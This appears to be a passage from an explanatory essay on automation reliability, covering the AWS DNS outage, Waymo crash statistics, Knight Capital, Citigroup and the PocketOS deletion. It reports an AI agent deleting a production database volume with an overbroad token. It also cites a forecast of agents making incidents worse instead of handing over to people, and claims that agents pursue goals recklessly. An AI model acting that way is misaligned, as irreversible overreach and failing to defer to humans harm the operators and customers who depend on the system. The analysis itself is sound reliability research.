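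The record emptied at 11:48 pm Pacific time. The engineers identified the DNS problem 50 minutes later and had restored all the records by 2:25 am. In *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), Hochstein discusses a conference talk in which Craig Howard of AWS explained what slowed them down. So many alerts were firing that the engineers took fifteen minutes to find the one that identified the underlying problem. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that many flashing red lights would confuse operators.

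The outage continued after the record was repaired. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, manages its physical machines through short-term "leases" that depend on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired, and when DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out, which created still more work. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, so the engineers worked one out during the outage. They eventually restarted some of the machines running the software and limited the incoming work. The automation handled routine renewals, and the engineers had to handle a case nobody had planned for, which is the kind of leftover task Bainbridge described.

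Another safety mechanism then made things worse. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, rely on automatic health checks to remove faulty equipment. Because network settings were reaching new servers late, healthy equipment sometimes failed the checks and was removed. At 9:36 am, engineers turned off automatic removal, which fixed the connection errors. Full recovery came at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after the first failure.

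Hochstein counts five reliability mechanisms that contributed to the original DNS fault, including the multiple Enactors and the clean-up process. He considers each a sensible design decision. The outage therefore fits his conjecture well, as well as Perrow's description of complex interactions.

The ordinary-failure view explains less here than it does for the Kiro outage, because AWS's account describes no operator typing a wrong command and no permission that was too broad. Asking whether a person could have done the same is also less useful, because people could not realistically do this job by hand. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like DynamoDB and describes automation as crucial to keeping them up to date.

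However, people created the defect. After the outage, AWS built a formal model of the system (a mathematical description that software can check for errors) and found that the race was not in the original design. Engineers had introduced it through later changes, and it had no effect until the timing was wrong. In Reason's classification, this is a latent condition, which people can also create in systems run by hand.

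Autonomy mattered because no person checked the live plan before the clean-up process deleted it. Speed's role is less obvious. The race occurred because one Enactor was unusually slow while another was quick, so slowing them all equally would not have removed the defect. Rechecking the plan's age just before overwriting the record probably would have prevented the failure. Speed did more harm afterwards, when the addresses disappeared too quickly for anyone to react.

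### A forecast about AI agents as first responders

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents to cause a harder version of this problem. Hochstein is responding to Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that agents should handle alerts first and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein thinks some teams will adopt the idea and the agents will often succeed. But to fix anything, the agents will need permission to change live systems without asking.

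He forecasts that the agents will eventually face an incident too complex for them to fix, and that they will make it worse with a series of attempted repairs instead of calling a person. The people who join late will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, and they may have to counteract agents that are still making changes.

A controller that can handle many different situations has to be complex, and a more complex controller is harder for people to understand when it fails. The forecast relies on this trade-off. Hochstein thinks that more capable agents will be even harder to predict, because greater ability won't make them behave more like people. He points to the security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would. Tane would answer that a well-designed agent recognises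 when it is stuck and hands over the evidence it has gathered. Their disagreement is therefore partly about whether agents can reliably recognise their own limits.

The PocketOS deletion, four months before the forecast, partly fit this pattern, because the agent turned a small fault into a far larger one before anyone got involved. But the agent was not responding to an outage, and its single command was easy to understand. Clearly confirming the forecast would require a record showing that agents worsened an existing incident and that untangling their changes delayed the people who took over. Teams can avoid this scenario by leaving repairs to an engineer, as the Kiro service team largely does.

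### The incidents that automation prevents

Lists of automation failures leave out the failures that automation prevented. AWS promises a public summary when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers, but not when one Enactor fails and another carries on without customers noticing. The public record therefore shows a much larger share of the harm that reliability mechanisms cause than of the harm they prevent.

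This omission also affects Hochstein's conjecture. Suppose a service would have 100 outages a year without automatic recovery. Engineers add a recovery mechanism that prevents 99 of them but causes one new outage. The service now has two outages a year, half of them caused by the mechanism. Someone who reads only the incident reports might conclude that the mechanism is dangerous, although it has cut outages by 98%. As engineers eliminate more of the common faults, a larger share of the remaining failures will involve the safeguards, even if the safeguards work very well.

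Even if the conjecture is true, then, automation may not make a system less reliable overall. But counting outages isn't enough to tell, since the one new outage could do more harm than the 99 it replaced. AWS seems to have judged its DNS automation worth keeping. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage, but only until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

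## The view that automation trades many small failures for fewer, larger ones

People often misread a number, forget a step or look away from the road, but most of these errors do little harm because each affects one customer, one record or one car. A machine doesn't get tired or distracted, so it can prevent many of them. But the failures that remain may be ones its designers did not foresee, and they may do more damage. On this view, automation makes a company less like Firm A, with its hundred small payroll errors a year, and more like Firm B, with its one-in-ten chance of a ruinous failure in one night.

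On this view, automated systems fail less often than people, but their failures have a heavier tail, meaning that extreme losses are more likely. The claim about the tail can seem true when it is false, because removing small failures makes disasters a larger share of those that remain. Removing common faults has the same effect on the share of failures that involve safeguards. Automation adds to the tail only if disasters become more frequent or more severe.

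### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured case. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, police records provide a comparison with human drivers, and one operator, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. Driverless cars also make it possible to study autonomy almost separately from speed, because they turn and change lanes at roughly the same pace as human drivers. The main difference is that nobody on board checks the car's decisions. The cars aren't completely autonomous, since Waymo's can send a remote employee a request for help in unusual situations.

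Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a recent independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. They found 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They then removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. They read the narrative for each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

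The researchers judged only 22% of the crashes in the federal records to be clearly reportable to police. Waymo's cars, driving without a human driver, had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared that rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. The judgements were subjective, but the records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked clearly reportable and in only 16% of those ruled out.

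Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It uses the same federal reports but counts only crashes above a certain severity, such as those that injured someone or set off an airbag. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, again excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported. Waymo's researchers describe these methods in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent of which covers 56.7 million miles.

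| Comparison | Outcome | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
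| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from the crash counts implied by its percentages, assuming the benchmark is exact. They therefore account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which could be larger. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's adjustments and its smaller area probably explain much of the gap. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city, whereas the IIHS rates imply 76% fewer. The size of the driverless cars' advantage in any one city therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

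Small samples also explain some odd results. The IIHS researchers found a crash rate in Austin about 3% above the human rate, but it came from only two Waymo crashes. Their estimate for crashes involving cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it came from only three crashes, so the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above. With several times the mileage, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

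Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) made this point in its headline about the IIHS study, and also suggested that San Francisco's weaker result might reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. The IIHS president, David Harkey, acknowledged in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". The average driver is the right benchmark for asking what happens when automation replaces drivers as they are, but a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have ridden with a sober professional. Waymo says the public data don't allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

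A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent cars. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the difference. The study doesn't separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

The results also come from a single company, Waymo. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all of them but compares only the mix of crash types, which cannot show who crashes more often. An earlier analysis, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), suggests that in San Francisco the driverless cars of General Motors' Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, but it covered only about one million Waymo miles and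 three-quarters of a million Cruise miles. Removing the driver doesn't guarantee a low crash rate, so Waymo's record is evidence of what a well-run system can achieve.

### Whether the remaining crashes are worse

In Waymo's figures, serious crashes fell more than minor ones relative to human drivers, the opposite of what we would expect if automation left behind mostly severe failures. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, of which 58, or nearly 6%, would have been serious or fatal. Waymo had about 183, of which three, or under 2%, were serious or fatal. The adjustment for unreported injuries cannot explain this difference, because Waymo applies it only to the wider injury category, which makes the human share of serious crashes look smaller than it is.

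The types of crash suggest that Waymo's software can do a lot to avoid running off the road or misjudging a turn, but much less to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the expected 169. In many of those, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Among the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS sample, other drivers hit a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo hit another vehicle twice. The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the sample's 64 crashes.

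Empty cars account for some of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of those 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

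For crashes that involve one car at a time, the evidence contradicts the claim of a heavier tail. But supporters of the claim usually worry about other failures, such as a faulty update that reaches every car on the same night. In a June 2026 update, Waymo estimated that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent one serious or fatal crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. A shared fault would have to cause about 46 such crashes in a year to cancel that year's benefit. Waymo has had three in its entire driverless record, so no fault on that scale has occurred. How reassuring this is depends on how much the absence of such a fault so far can prove about theent risk.

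### The rule of three

A system that has never had a certain failure may still have a substantial chance of one. Suppose each trial has the same independent chance *p* of ending in the failure. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

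When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. Statisticians call the method for estimating this upper limit the rule of three.

Waymo's driverless cars, for example, had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS researchers studied. The upper bound on their rate is therefore 3/50, or 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. The upper bound is nearly three times the human rate, so the record was consistent with Waymo's cars being much safer than people or considerably more dangerous. Drivers with exactly the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars would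 have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash (3/0.022) to bring the bound down to the human rate.

The same calculation works for the three cities where Waymo reports no serious or fatal crashes at all.

| Record without a failure | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Better than people at 95% confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal crashes, Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Yes |
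| Serious or fatal crashes, Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | Yes, narrowly |
| Serious or fatal crashes, Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 | No |
| Fatal crashes, IIHS study areas | 50 | 0.06 | 0.022 | No |

All four records are perfect, but only the first is strong evidence. The rarer the failure, the longer a clean record has to be to count as strong evidence. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made the same point about Waymo's 6.1 million miles of supervised testing, which were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. Severe collisions were much rarer, so detecting differences in them required more driving.

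Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the original argument about driving in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe as human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

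Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, but with paying passengers instead of in testing. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its serious category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counts can have been fatal. At the human rate in the IIHS study, we would expect about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If the true average were six, three or fewer would still occur about 15% of the time.

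The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, which shared faults violate. Millions of miles of driving provide strong evidence about errors that strike one car at a time. They provide much weaker evidence about a defect in software that every car runs, because all the cars would fail together and the whole fleet would effectively count as one trial. Waymo has offered public driverless rides for about six years. If each year counts as one trial, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the yearly chance of a fleet-wide disaster (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials). Nobody thinks the true figure is near that high, but the crash record can't justify a lower one. Engineers have to justify it from the design, for example by showing that updates reach a few cars first. Waymo also pools its results across software releases, so a long record partly describes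 versions no longer in use.

### Rates and totals in software changes

In software development, AI's clearest effect so far has been on speed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Autonomy probably rose too, since the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

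The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Since the typical change had grown from 35 to 61 lines, a steady revert rate may mean fewer errors per line. On this evidence, AI did not make the average change noticeably worse.

But the harm to customers depends on the total number of failures, which rises with the number of changes even when the failure rate is flat. The number of changes at the company in the study grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were contributing, so a constant failure rate would have meant 3.1 times as many failures. The researchers estimate that AI use increased each developer's total pull requests by 80% and reverts by 40%, so the number of reverts rose even though the rate per change fell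 by about 22%.

Whether the extra failures are worth it depends on what the extra changes achieve. A company that ships twice as many useful features may accept twice as many small faults, but it would be less willing to accept twice as many outages. Reverts are a poor measure of outages, because engineers end some outages with a new change instead of a revert, and a revert that removes a misspelt label counts the same as one that ends an outage. He and colleagues say that their measures miss incidents and cannot rule out a decline in quality. The company they studied was also unusually well placed to succeed, because it had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

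Survey evidence is less reassuring. DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its latest annual report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025). The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's finding that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability", which broadly means more failed releases and unplanned repairs. The survey also linked AI to faster delivery. However, it relies on people's accounts of their own work, and an association doesn't show that AI caused the instability. Organisations that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways.

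The most alarming figures are also the least reliable. In *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a post on a personal blog, 7ynk3r (2026) cites a 2026 DORA report for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both figures could describe the same teams over the same period only if those teams cut their pull requests by more than half (1.6 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.47), but the post associates AI with more work per team. The figures may come from different samples. The post also mentions a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. A company that also doubled its output from 100 changes to 200 would go from five failures to 12.

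None of these software studies compares how often agents and engineers cause harm when given the same operational tasks, such as restoring a database or changing permissions. They mostly measure code that AI helped to write, while the Kiro and PocketOS cases involved commands that an agent ran. A fair comparison would need a count of the work done, a common definition of failure and a measure of severity, all of which the driving studies have. Until someone publishes such a comparison, outsiders cannot check Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools.

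An individual company can still apply the rule of three to its own agent. Suppose the agent has completed 3,000 maintenance tasks without issuing a destructive command. At 95% confidence, its rate of destructive commands could still be as high as one in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, it would issue about ten in a year of 10,000 similar tasks.

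## Whether speed leaves time to intervene

The driving and software studies count how often failures happen. The harm from each failure also depends on how long it runs before someone stops it, and on how much the system gets done in that time. When a system keeps repeating the same faulty action, a rough formula is:

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes to detect and stop the failure

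Suppose a clerk sends one wrong payment a minute, and a colleague takes ten minutes to notice and stop them, by which time ten payments have gone wrong. If software made the same error 600 times a minute, it would send 6,000 wrong payments in those ten minutes. To limit the damage to ten payments, someone would have to stop the software within one second, which is too short for a person to read an alert, let alone act on it.

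Autonomy affects the last term of the formula because a system that works for hours between check-ins gives people fewer chances to notice a fault, even if it acts slowly. If nobody checks the clerk's work during an eight-hour night shift, 480 payments go wrong, as many as the fast software gets wrong in 48 seconds while someone is watching it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, the software that sends orders to exchanges, cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

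The router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those out until it had filled the original. It still contained code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and they didn't retest the feature. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work.

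When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The router averaged about 89,000 trades a minute, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, or $115 per trade. At the same loss per trade, a person placing one order a minute over the same period would have lost about $5,000 in total. A person would probably also have noticed that the customer's order had already been filled. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

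Speed probably increased the other two terms of the formula as well. Knight traded so much that it moved prices. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, which would have made many of its trades more expensive. The tool staff used to monitor Knight's positions also fell behind during heavy trading, so its reports were inaccurate when staff most needed them. A system that acts twice as fast may therefore cause more than twice the loss.

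Most of the delay came after Knight's staff noticed that something was wrong. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as the market opened. But that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

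Knight had a much better chance to intervene before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had 89 minutes to act before trading began at 9:30. After that, at the average rate of loss, they would have had about six seconds to stop the router before Knight lost $1 million.

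The ordinary-failure view explains how this failure started. A technician missed a server, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have caught the mistake. But the same mistake would have cost Knight far less if the router had been slow.

### Citigroup, May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the error and approved the order, and the software carried it out at a deliberately slow pace. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's London-based trading business over the incident and published separate accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

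On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that wasn't working. According to the PRA, the software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader saw the number they expected and went ahead, although other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

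The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override, without having to scroll through them, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion. This was a slip in Reason's sense. The software had very little autonomy up to this point, since the trader had to approve each step.

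The remaining orders went to an algorithm that divides a large order into small pieces and sells them over the rest of the day. It began selling at 08:56:40 and had sold $1.4 billion of shares, or about $100 million a minute, by the time the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Several European share indices fell sharply during the selling, one by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

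The algorithm's pace probably prevented a much larger loss. It had received orders worth $189 billion and sold less than 1% of that in 14 minutes, partly because other controls suspended many of the orders. If it had tried to sell everything at once, the trader would have had almost no time to cancel.

The delays were also different from Knight's:

- **08:56:46:** Within six seconds of the start, the trading system had generated 284 alerts about orders that were too large. A desk covering for colleagues on leave was responsible for monitoring them, but it didn't escalate them.
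- **09:07:** The trader opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's entry and saw that the desk's position was badly wrong and getting worse.
- **09:10:30:** After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders.
- **09:31:** A second monitoring team emailed the desk about the incident. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

While the sell orders were executing, the covering desk was checking newswires to find out why prices were moving. It did not learn that its own bank was involved until after the trader had cancelled the orders.

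About three-quarters of Citigroup's 14 minutes passed before anyone recognised the error, so a better alarm would have helped more there. Most of Knight's 45 minutes passed after staff had seen that something was wrong, so Knight would have benefited more from a clear rule for disconnecting the router.

### PocketOS, April 2026

People often cite the PocketOS deletion as a warning about speed because an AI agent destroyed the company's database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the best-known account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway, the cloud provider, gave its own account in a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

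In both accounts, the agent sent a single command and Railway's system carried it out immediately. The nine-second figure comes from Crane, and Abdelwahab doesn't give one.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the access token that the agent used. Crane created it to manage web domains and wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available, but he conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

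Crane's account of the loss is out of date. When he wrote it, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and he was helping car-rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The deletion happened on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, and Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss". The lasting harm was probably the disruption and the hours of manual work.

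It is less clear what happened to the backups. Crane believed they were gone because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume would delete them. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. But about a month earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer in the support thread *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026) that the company did not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. Perhaps the disaster backups were meant only for hardware failures and support staff didn't offer them to customers.

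Another customer used the same command eleven days before PocketOS's agent did. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer wrote in the first person and didn't mention an agent, so a person may well have sent the command. No recovery is reported in the thread. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and then published a widely read post, which may have got him more attention than an ordinary support request would.

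### One command compared with many

A slower agent would probably have done PocketOS just as much harm. An agent that sent one command an hour would still have deleted the volume with that command. The formula can be rewritten to show why:

loss = loss per action × number of actions completed before someone stops the failure

Stopping a system once it starts to fail can only prevent the actions after the first. At Knight, each trade cost about $115 on average, so stopping the router after 1,000 trades would have limited the loss to around $115,000. At PocketOS, the first action did all the damage, so stopping the system afterward would not have reduced it.

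Knight couldn't simply take back its trades either, so irreversibility alone doesn't explain the difference. The important factor is how much of the total loss comes from the first action. The GitLab engineer who deleted a production database by hand in 2017 noticed within a second or two, but was already too late.

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | A technician missed one of eight servers | A trader typed a number into the wrong field | An agent chose to delete a volume |
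| Decision to proceed | Software following fixed rules | The trader, despite warnings | The agent |
| Pace | About 89,000 trades a minute | About $100 million of sales a minute | One command |
| Time until the failure stopped | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes | Nine seconds, with nobody stopping it |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million | About three days without recent data |
| Likely effect of stopping it in half the time | Roughly half the loss | Roughly half the loss | None |

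For a single destructive command, the useful delay comes between the command and its effect. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, an owner who notices the deletion within that time can restore it, but may lose everything by noticing later. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API (the interface that programs use) gave them none. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, well inside a 48-hour window. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that Railway had extended the window to deletions through the API, so that neither a script nor an agent could wipe out data at once.

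A separate backup does a similar job. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), copies in another region didn't protect the fund, but it also had a backup with a different company.

Even with destructive commands, speed matters over many tasks, because a faster agent issues more commands in a day and will probably reach a dangerous one sooner. Abdelwahab argues that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He offers no figures, but if an agent did behave this way, a single error would become a continuing failure, and the agent's speed would increase the loss.

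### Speed as an aid to recovery

Machines can also detect and stop failures faster than people, so the danger depends on how fast a system acts compared with how fast something can stop it. In the payments example, an automatic check that stops the software within one second limits the damage to ten payments, the same number as when a colleague takes ten minutes to stop the slow clerk.

In the Citigroup incident, automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the $444 billion basket before the algorithm started selling. While it was running, four more automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. Together, the blocks and controls stopped or suspended orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, although the algorithm had already sold small parts of some of the suspended orders. The people responsible for monitoring stopped nothing in that time. The trader then cancelled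 most of what was left.

However, these controls simply compared orders with limits that people had set in advance, and they couldn't buy back shares that the algorithm had already sold. The regulators also fined Citigroup about £62 million in total for weaknesses in its controls, so better ones might have stopped the whole basket. The incident shows that automatic checks can contain a fast failure when someone has anticipated its symptoms, but not how well they handle failures with unfamiliar symptoms.

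Diagnosing a failure usually takes longer than blocking an oversized order, even for a machine. The agent that helps run Kiro's own service took just under 14 minutes to diagnose one night-time problem. A diagnosis that fast could save hours in a long outage, but at its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost more than $140 million in 14 minutes.

Automatic rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version when something goes wrong, is faster because it doesn't need a full diagnosis, but it does need a safe version to return to. Knight Capital's staff effectively tried a rollback when they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, but orders with the reused flag kept arriving and activated the old code there. Software that automatically removed the newest code would have caused the same problem sooner.

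Disconnecting the router would have been safer because it would have stopped the trades whichever version was at fault. Software could have detected the fault quickly, since the router was sending far too many orders for the number it received. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

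Automatic responses can also go wrong quickly. During the AWS outage of October 2025, automatic health checks kept taking healthy equipment out of service until engineers turned that feature off. An unnecessary pause in trading costs a broker some business, but the broker can resume once someone has checked the system. Pausing is much less useful in a tightly coupled process, such as flying an aircraft, where stopping may be more dangerous than continuing.

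## Whether one fault spreads further

The failures at Knight Capital, Citigroup and PocketOS each began in one place, so someone could in principle have contained each by stopping a single router, algorithm or command. A fault is harder to contain when it is present in many places. A company that replaces 1,000 clerks with 1,000 copies of a program may make fewer errors in total, but all the copies share the program's defects.

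Two clerks usually make mistakes for unrelated reasons, such as tiredness or a misread digit, so one clerk's error doesn't make the other's more likely. Copies of an ordinary program generally handle the same input in the same way, even when that way is wrong. But they fail together only if they meet the same conditions at about the same time, which is why a shared defect can go unnoticed for months.

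### Correlation and the worst day

Suppose that *n* operators each have a probability *p* of failing on a given day, and that the failures of any two operators have the same correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one operator's failure doesn't change another's chance of failing, and if *r* is 1, they all fail together or not at all.

The average number of failures is *np* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, has two sources. Each operator contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*):

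variance = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is roughly the size of a typical swing. For 1,000 operators with a 1% chance of failure each:

| Correlation | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Chance that one operator fails if another has | Equivalent number of independent operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
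| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 2% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 11% | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 100% | 1 |

With a thousand operators, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the swings ten times as large as they would be if errors were independent. The last column shows *n* divided by the term in square brackets, which is the number of independent operators that would even out one another's errors equally well. For a thousand operators at this correlation, that number is ten.

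Different patterns of failure can produce the same correlation, so the formula doesn't determine how many operators fail on a bad day. Suppose a shared fault brings down all 1,000 operators about one day in 1,000, and on every other day they fail independently at a rate of 0.9%. The average is still ten failures a day and the correlation is still about 0.1, but almost every day has around nine failures, and there is about a 70% chance that the shared fault doesn't occur in a given year. A manager who compared this group with fully independent operators over such a year would probably prefer this group, though it is more dangerous, because it would average about nine failures a day instead of ten.

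The formula includes neither autonomy nor speed, and slow, closely supervised machines can still be highly correlated if they share a design. Speed affects how many copies fail before anyone reacts, and autonomy can remove the people who might have reacted differently from one another.

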